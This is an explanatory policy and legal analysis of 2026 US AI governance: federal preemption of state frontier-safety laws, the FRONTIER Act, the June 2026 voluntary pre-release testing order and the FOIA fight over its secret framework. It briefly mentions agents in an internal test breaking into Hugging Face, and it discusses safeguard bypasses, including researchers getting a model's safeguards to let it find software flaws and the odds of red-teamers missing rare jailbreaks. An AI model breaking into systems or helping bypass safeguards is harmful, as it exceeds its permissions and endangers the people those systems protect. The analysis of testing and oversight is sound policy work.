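**The litigation group.** The Justice Department can ask a federal court to strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. There is no federal statute on frontier safety that SB 53 could conflict with, so the order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected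 farms were in other states. SB 53 treats developers from California and elsewhere alike, which also helps the state. A claim that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak might do better, but much would depend on the exact disclosure required.

**The Commerce list.** The order directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that make AI models change truthful answers, or that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution. The second criterion could cover the frontier safety laws, since they mostly require disclosure. The list has no legal force, but the litigation group can use it to choose which laws to challenge, and the order tied some broadband money to it. A delay in publishing the list therefore leaves state laws in effect, but state officials don't know whether a law will cost them federal funds, and this uncertainty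 may discourage legislators.

The order asked the Federal Trade Commission to issue a statement explaining when a state law that requires changes to truthful AI outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The argument is that a company forced to alter a true answer would be deceiving its customers. Even if a court accepted this, it would barely affect SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, because none of them requires a model to give particular answers. The statement would also be the commission's opinion, which courts would not have to follow.

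In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating the development of AI, which the order could not do. It argued that AI development is an interstate activity that affects national security. States would keep their general laws, including those protecting children, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also advised Congress against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. A statute that followed only these recommendations would remove state safety rules and leave no obvious agency to write federal ones.

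None of this had much visible effect on the largest states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and said when announcing it, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She had first proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but legislators negotiated it back to 72 hours. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order.

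### The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine preemption with federal duties for developers. Their draft of June 4, 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

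Seven weeks later the two introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as referred to committee on July 23. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. According to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state or local government could "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

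- disclosure of how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including its test results;
- audits and other outside assessments of that work;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases. They would lose the power to write their own versions of the federal rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking those rules.

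The clause goes further than an ordinary ceiling. A ceiling set at 72 hours would let a state keep its own 72-hour rule and penalties. The FRONTIER Act would remove all state obligations on the subject, whether stricter than, weaker than or identical to the federal rule.

The clause's reach depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the act passes, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53, in force since January 2026. It could also mean any obligation beyond those in federal law, or any that would not exist without the state statute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports a broad reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause targets. The ban on *enforcing* state requirements also supports that reading. But a summary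 is not part of the law, and courts often hesitate to displace state laws without clear wording. If Congress means to end SB 53, it should name the law or give a date.

It is similarly unclear whether the clause blocks state rules for auditors. It covers audits, but bars only obligations on AI developers. A state could argue that it may still make auditors register and prove their independence, as in the original version of AB 1405, as long as it does not require developers to hire them.

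According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarized, Trahan was reworking the bill in November 2026. The new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, making the federal law a minimum standard. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The midterm elections strengthened her position by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers, though the President could still veto a bill from the new Congress.

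With a federal deadline of 72 hours, the revised clause would displace California's 15-day deadline but not the deadlines in New York and Illinois. Whole statutes are harder to compare, partly because they define large developers differently. New York puts its extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A new company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would therefore count as large under the federal bill but not in New York. An established company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years would count as large only in New York.

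The laws also define an incident differently. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would more clearly require a report. New York's law is therefore stricter about some companies but weaker about some incidents. Courts would probably have to compare the laws provision by provision, unless Congress gave an agency that job.

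### The cost of several regimes

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Their concern has some basis, because after a serious incident in 2027 a developer could have to notify three state governments under two different deadlines. Its reports would cover a security weakness that it might not yet have fixed. The developer would also pay fees and update its registration in New York and Illinois. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as yet another state standard at odds with the administration's policy.

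More states may follow. Legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states by July 2026, according to lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May. Lau and colleagues expected states to move faster than Congress after the midterms, in which Democrats won full control of six more state governments. But the bill count is a poor measure of activity on frontier safety, because it also includes bills on deepfakes, hiring and chatbots. Only three states had passed frontier safety laws of the California type.

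Those three laws are also much alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described them as using the same core template. The Illinois law also prevents cities and counties in the state from adding their own AI rules. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster expected the New York amendments to make compliance across states easier. A developer can write one safety framework for all three laws, report every incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor who satisfies Illinois. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the remaining cost of duplicate filings is probably small. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties, although they must still report incidents and publish a short document with each new frontier model.

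The states already offer a way to reduce the duplication. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option follows the federal rule and, in New York, sends the state a copy of each report. Breaking the federal rule also breaks the state law. Illinois lets a federal rule replace its whole act, but only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits. A 15-day federal reporting deadline would presumably qualify only in California, while a 72-hour deadline could satisfy all three states. No such federal rule exists yet.

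A uniform national rule will become more valuable if state laws diverge. If ten states each required a different audit, with its own tests and demands for access to a model's weights, a developer would spend a lot of money on overlapping work, and each additional auditor would be another possible source of leaks. A federal agency could also use classified threat information that state officials lack. These are good reasons for a national rule and, once that rule is working, for barring states from exceeding some of its technical requirements.

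### Losing state rules before federal ones exist

The objection that defeated the moratorium also applies, less strongly, to the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would take effect when the President signed the bill, before most of the main federal duties began. If he signed it on March 1, 2027, and courts read the clause as covering existing state laws, those within its scope would be preempted that day.

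| Duty | State rules | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Unenforceable from March 1, 2027 | Commerce must open a reporting channel by August 28, 2027 |
| Publish a safety framework | Unenforceable from March 1, 2027 | Due by March 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois could not begin its audits in January 2028 | Due by March 1, 2028 |

A few federal duties would apply immediately, such as publishing a report with each new model and telling law enforcement about imminent danger to life. But for up to six months, a long time in an industry where models change every few months, a developer that lost control of a model might have no duty to tell any state and no official channel for telling the federal government.

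The gap could also last longer than the bill allows, and states could not fill it in the meantime. The official in charge would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Commerce Department took 317 days just to propose its reporting rule under the 2023 order. At that pace, the official would publish a first proposal in January 2028, less than two months before the developers' own frameworks were due.

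A permanent ban on state rules would cause a different problem as training becomes more efficient. The bill would let the official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, federal law would not require them to report. States could not require it either, because the preemption clause refers to AI developers in general, not only those above the threshold. Congress would have to amend the statute to make these developers report.

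State laws can be delayed too. Illinois put off its audits for 18 months after the governor signed the law, and as of December 4, 2026, only California's law was in force. But California had been collecting reports for eleven months by then, under a law that took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* described the state as building up evidence for later regulation while the federal debate was stalled. If preemption ended the state programs early, federal officials would lose much of that experience.

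Congress could avoid most of the gap by having each state rule lapse on the day the matching federal duty takes effect. Developers would then always have rules to follow, though they would have to comply with several sets of them for somewhat longer, probably a year or two. The state provisions on substitute federal rules already work roughly this way, since a state can designate a federal rule only once it exists. This change would not settle whether states may demand more afterwards, which is where the July bill and the November redraft differ.

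## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

While the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI development, it was writing a federal scheme for testing the most capable models before release. President Trump signed the scheme on June 2, 2026, as Executive Order 14409. Developers can choose whether to take part.

### Why the White House acted

In April 2026 Anthropic shared a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only with selected partners, The Information reported. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code attackers use to break in through them. The partners were supposed to use it for defense. Their program, Project Glasswing, had about 50 member organizations before Anthropic expanded it in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

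Anthropic also found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Organizations can take days or weeks to install a fix once a flaw is public, so an attacker with such a model could attack many of them before they do.

Fear that models like Mythos could threaten national security and the economy led to the order, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). The cyber ability that could make these models dangerous is also useful to the people who maintain software, provided they get the model before attackers do. The order therefore selects models by their cyber ability and offers early access to organizations that run critical infrastructure.

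### The canceled signing

President Trump was first due to sign the order on the afternoon of May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

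David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, had called him beforehand and reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become mandatory and slow American companies down. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, listed Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the order's other opponents and OpenAI among its supporters. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend.

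The later changes support Trump's own account. The White House shortened the period of government access, and Trump signed the new version in private. If attendance had been the only problem, the White House could have kept the text and chosen another date.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole May draft, which is nearly identical to the version in the Federal Register. Apart from small changes of wording, there are two differences:

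- The draft let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before release to other partners. The signed order allows up to 30.
- The draft had the three lead departments consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. The signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, through that director.

Members of the administration first considered requiring companies to give officials early access, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported. The administration then drafted a voluntary review of up to 90 days and finally settled on 30. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

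The May draft already barred using the section to create mandatory licensing, and the signed order repeats that ban word for word. Sacks therefore got a shorter review but no new protection against the danger he had reportedly warned of. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the tech industry.

### What the order provides

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer systems. Its 30-day and 60-day deadlines fell on July 2 and August 1, 2026.

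| Task | Office in charge | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body | July 2 |
| Strengthen the defense of military systems | Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon | July 2 |
| Issue binding security directives for civilian agencies, and help bodies such as rural hospitals get security tools, including covered models where appropriate | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | July 2 |
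| Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs | Secretary of the Treasury | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cyber specialists | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Develop classified tests of cyber ability and a threshold for covered models | Secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | August 1 |
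| Design the voluntary testing framework with developers | The same three secretaries | August 1 |

Section 3 contains the last two tasks and everything else that concerns the release of frontier models.

The three departments develop the classified tests, and the NSA's director determines whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others at the Pentagon. The order's wording is slightly unclear, because the sentence giving the NSA's director this power follows a clause about the threshold and might mean only that he sets the threshold. The more sensible reading is that he also rules on individual models.

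Unlike the computing threshold in the 2023 order, a test of ability also covers skilled models built with little computation, and the NSA can adjust it without a new rulemaking. But the test considers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary cyber skills would not be a covered frontier model under this order.

**Access for the government.** A developer can give officials a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model before public release. Many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe the officials' access as 30 days before public release.

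The order makes government access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A developer would want all of these before handing over its most valuable product. Insider risk is the danger that an official or contractor with legitimate access steals the model or leaks its weaknesses. The restriction on use matters because the NSA also conducts espionage and might find a model that is good at hacking useful for more than testing. The order does not define any of these requirements or set a penalty for breaking them.

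Developers and the government together choose trusted partners to receive early access to a model, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A water utility on the list could repair its systems before the model's general release, while a utility left off, or a security company whose competitor was on the list, would have to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw this as a way for officials to pick winners and losers, but thought the drawbacks acceptable given the cyber threat.

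### One model from first notice to release

Suppose a developer expects to finish a model with strong hacking skills in early 2027 and decides to take part. The intervals below are assumptions, except for the 30 days of government access.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order settles | What it leaves to the testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | Developers can ask while a model is still under development | Which office answers, and what the developer must provide |
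| February 1 | The NSA's director finds that it is covered | He decides, on the basis of cyber ability | How long he may take, and whether the developer can contest the result |
| February 1 to March 3 | Officials test the model | Access lasts no more than 30 days | Whether officials get the model's weights or only use it remotely, and whether they test it with its safeguards switched off |
| March 3 | Trusted partners get the model | The developer and the government choose them together | What happens if they disagree, and how long this stage lasts |
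| March 31 | The developer releases the model to everyone | Section 3 creates no license or permit | What officials expect if the tests have found something dangerous |

The whole process takes 79 days, and the order sets a time limit on only 30 of them. The NSA could take longer to decide, or the partner stage could last for months, without violating the order. If the director had found on February 1 that the model was not covered, the developer could have released it that day.

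The developer might not learn its exact scores, since under the order officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". It could also leave the process at any point. In late July, days before the framework was due, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. The finished framework may resolve them, but the administration did not publish it.

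### How voluntary the review is

The order does not let any official block a release, but two episodes in June 2026 gave developers reason to wonder what would happen if they refused a request.

The first began on June 12, when an export-control letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Commerce dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's published list of commitments included early government access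 to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Commerce had used a mandatory power against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed an order inviting companies to share their models. Anthropic renewed its promise to share models while the dispute was being settled, though it had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years.

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT‑5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began the restricted release on June 26 with around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under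 restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave officials the names of customers and the officials responded with feedback.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process as a "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company agreed to the request because it considered this "the strongest path to broader availability". It seems to have expected that refusing would delay the model longer. It released GPT‑5.6 to the public on July 9, after further government tests and 13 days after the restricted release.

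Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release, and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official also pointed to the order's clause on licensing.

That clause is narrower than this answer implies. It only prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory license. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers officials have under other laws, so Commerce could require an export license for a model without violating the order, if the export statute allowed it.

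Critics have focused on these other powers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning them into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, described an informal licensing system without consistent rules. In October, after officials had finished the framework, Adam Conner still called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

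A voluntary review becomes compulsory in practice when developers that refuse it can expect to lose something they need. The Commerce Department could send export letters to developers that skip the review, or agencies could buy only from those that take part. Banks and insurers might insist on a government-tested model even if no official asked them to. Congress could also require the review by law. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) thought the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

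A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would make government review mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access for 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, they could release the model anyway. The June order has no such protection against government delays because, in theory, developers don't have to wait for the government.

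The best evidence for the administration's position would be a developer that refused a review, released a covered model on its own schedule and suffered no consequences. Neither of the June cases fits that description. They are also only two cases, both from before the framework existed, and OpenAI had reportedly supported the order. The review seems voluntary in law but risky for a leading developer to refuse.

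"Licensing" doesn't quite describe the voluntary review either, because a license gives its holder some assurance. US officials had tested Anthropic's models before their June launch, and the Commerce Department still stopped foreign access to them three days later. A developer that takes part in the review may face the delay of a licensing system without getting permission it can rely on.

After the signing was canceled, Frazier and Rozenshtein gave the best argument for having the order anyway. They expected that without it, officials would keep getting access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The June request to OpenAI fits that description fairly well. Even companies that dislike government reviews would be better off with a settled process, as long as they could find out what it requires and officials kept to it.

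### What 30 days of testing can and cannot find

Thirty days should be enough to learn whether a model has certain dangerous skills. Testers can give it known software flaws, see whether it writes working exploits, and compare it with older models on the same tasks. A working exploit shows officials that the model has the skill, but a failure is less conclusive. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produce the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own "under the conditions tested". An attacker with better tools or more patience might get further, and OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model.

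Safeguards are harder to test than skills, because testers have to imagine every way someone might get around them. Before the June release of Anthropic's models, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to get around their safeguards, according to Quartz. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Within three days of the release, the government was acting on the narrower technique that the Amazon researchers had found.

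Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report. If so, the missed bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic has a strong interest in that conclusion, although it also said that federal testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. A new filter then blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Officials would need some measure like this to decide which findings justify a delay.

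Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, and that testers try 50,000 prompts at random:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 0.39

The testers have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If 100 million people then send one prompt each, about 1,000 of them will get through. Although skilled testers do better than random guessing, skilled attackers do too.

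More computing power would help. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT‑5.6. To match that within 30 days, a government tester would need about 970 chips running day and night. The Commerce Department center that tested GPT‑5.6, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year for all its work, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It would probably need developers to supply the computing power, as Anthropic has offered to do.

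The number of staff may limit testing more than the number of days allowed. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. A single team testing such models one at a time could spend about 15 days on each, whether the order allowed 30 days or 90. For an office that small, the cut in May reduced testing by less than the change in days would imply. The longer period would still have given developers more time to fix a weakness and the team more time to test the model again.

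Testing a model before release doesn't cover changes the developer makes later. The Gottheimer bill would require another review after a substantial modification, but the June order has no provision for one. The order sets up the clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software but includes no request for developers to report new ways around a model's safeguards. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing.

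## The testing framework the White House did not publish

The June 2026 order gave officials until August 1 to design the testing framework with developers, and they apparently finished a day early. The seven-page document is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later quoted in court.

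On August 4 officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them that the White House would not release the framework's text, according to people who spoke to Semafor. They also promised a public event later in August to promote the framework. That event probably did not take place that month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on September 1, describes the summer's announcements in detail but does not mention it. On September 10 CBS News reported that the framework was still unreleased.

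In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* on September 9. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, led the letter. Two Democratic senators then asked officials how much the industry had influenced the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* on October 6.

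On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, formally refused to release the text. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no court ruling on that refusal by November 6. It is unclear whether anything changed between then and December 4.

### Who has seen it

News reports disagree about what the leading developers knew before the August 4 briefing. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reported that the three companies had sent comments before the deadline. But shortly before the briefing, Semafor reported that these three and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework".

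Both accounts can be true. In late July the definition of a frontier model and the exact review process were still undecided, so the companies may have commented on a draft that lacked the most important parts. Officials may also have changed the text after receiving the comments. Either way, three developers had a chance to influence the framework, and nobody outside the government seems to have had the final version before August 4.

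It is also unclear whether anyone left the briefing with a copy. Protect Democracy claims that officials shared the framework with selected companies, but a company that only heard a summary could not review the text with a lawyer. According to Stan, smaller developers and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were mostly absent from the briefing. Protect Democracy believed on September 1 that Congress had not seen the framework either.

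### What has leaked

The text itself does not seem to have leaked, but people briefed on it described parts of it to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the legal brief supporting its suit, collects what they said:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security. The framework apparently doesn't define "advanced capabilities" or "risk" clearly.
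- Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework places no restrictions on them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment with a log of who uses it, and restricts its own employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

If these descriptions are right, the framework settles some of what the June order left open. The limit on employees could slow down developers, which use their newest models to write code and do research. It could also make the review period safer, because a company that uses a model less has fewer chances to lose control of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were running in an internal test.

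The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model if someone finds a dangerous flaw, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities would therefore seem to need a review more than a closed one. The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials chose to include the exemption in the framework, and the public learned of it only because someone disclosed it.

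Accounts of the leaks also differ on whether the framework is classified. Constantin reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, while The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) described the framework itself as classified. The difference mattered once Protect Democracy asked for the text.

### The lawsuit

An agency that receives a FOIA request must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It normally has 20 business days to answer. A requester whose main activity is informing the public can ask for faster treatment if the matter is urgent, and the agency then has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it.

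Protect Democracy sent its requests on August 7 to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's BIS, which had sent Anthropic the export-control letter in June. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the framework's full text, the companies taking part and the legal authority for the framework. It asks for the same three things about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had announced on July 14 under the same order.

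Protect Democracy did not send its requests to the Departments of War and Homeland Security, which designed the framework and the classified tests with the Treasury. The group said it was not seeking classified material, but omitting these departments also means the lawsuit doesn't cover their files on how the framework was developed.

After ten days, only ONCD had given a substantive answer. It cited "limited resources" and expected to need more than 20 days. The science office wanted Protect Democracy to submit the request another way, and the Treasury and BIS did not reply. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, three days before the ordinary deadline for most of its requests. It asked the court to order a search by September 15 and the release of the records by September 30.

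Protect Democracy acknowledged that courts only occasionally grant such orders in FOIA cases. Its best precedents involve records that would have lost their value during the lawsuit. In 2006, for example, a judge ordered quick processing of records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping because Congress was holding hearings on the subject. Protect Democracy argued that information about the framework becomes outdated within weeks, since developers keep submitting new models. It also pointed to a deadline in Congress. GOLD EAGLE relies on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire on September 30.

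Even a complete victory on speed would only have brought the government's answer forward. An agency that must reply quickly can still claim exemptions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its requests to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programs. It dropped its demand for lists of participating developers.

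On October 30, 84 days after the original request, ONCD answered for all four offices. It had found 30 records and withheld all of them in full. The Information described this as a refusal despite the agreement. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and by when, but leave it free to claim exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily break the agreement.

### The exemptions

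An agency that withholds records during a lawsuit has to give the requester a list describing each record and the reason for withholding it, known as a Vaughn index after the 1973 case that established the practice. ONCD's index, as Bot Mutiny summarized it, covers these records:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft of the executive order, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
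| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Despite the refusal, the index shows that officials were approving trusted partners by June 25, more than five weeks before the framework existed, and were still doing so in mid-September. The only record ONCD produced on legal authority is a draft from before the order was signed. The index lists nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either nobody wrote them down or the four offices don't hold them.

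**Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. ONCD wrote that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the August remark that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or may have meant that the text was unclassified except for a few sentences about the tests. Officials may also have classified the document later. Long-standing classification rules allow this even after someone has requested a document, but a senior official has to direct it and consider each document separately.

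Judges seldom reject a detailed classification claim, and an anonymous remark to a reporter does not normally bind the government. Protect Democracy may have a better argument if officials showed the text to company employees without security clearances, because that would make it harder to believe the officials considered every line a national secret.

**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind GOLD EAGLE's protections. That act protects technical information that companies share with the government about threats and defenses. Officials wrote the framework themselves, so the act does not seem to cover most of it. The act does not clearly cover a list of customers either.

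In many national-security cases the exemption adds little protection of its own. The Justice Department (2025) summarized a September 2025 ruling in which the court asked under both Exemptions 1 and 3 whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A description of how the NSA measures hacking skill might reveal them, but a sentence telling developers which office to contact would not.

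**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from companies. It fits the 28 messages well because ONCD says the partners' names come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. Developers have an interest in keeping competitors away from their largest customers.

**Exemption 5** covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision. It probably protects the May draft. It is a much weaker basis for withholding the framework, because the privilege for internal deliberations does not cover the policy an agency adopts. Officials also presented the framework to outside companies, so it is no longer purely internal. ONCD also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But that privilege mainly protects advice to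 the President, and three departments wrote the framework for use with developers.

Whatever the exemption, an agency has to release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected ones. ONCD's weakest claim is probably that nothing in the seven pages can be separated. The public order already describes the 30-day access period and the selection of partners, and the framework must repeat or build on some of this. A judge could read the document in private and order the release of everything except the sensitive sentences.

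### FOIA's duty to publish

FOIA also requires agencies to publish some material without waiting for a request. They must print their general rules and statements of general policy in the Federal Register, and post online other policy statements and staff instructions that affect the public. Congress wanted to prevent secret law, meaning rules that officials apply to people who can't read them.

Being voluntary does not exempt a framework from this duty. A statement of policy need not bind anyone, and the statute also requires agencies to describe "all formal and informal procedures available". A process that lets any developer ask for a ruling on its model and offer the model for review looks very much like an informal procedure. The government could reply that the framework is an arrangement with a few companies and not a general policy, but that would be a weak argument because the scheme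 is open to any developer whose model meets the threshold. It would also confirm critics' complaints of favoritism.

Two larger obstacles remain. First, the exemptions limit the duty to publish as well as the duty to answer requests, so a properly classified framework could stay secret under either. Second, the remedy is limited. An agency that fails to print a rule in the Federal Register cannot use it against someone who had no actual notice of it. This would help a startup that officials penalized for skipping the review, but the framework supposedly contains no penalties, and the large developers got notice at the briefing.

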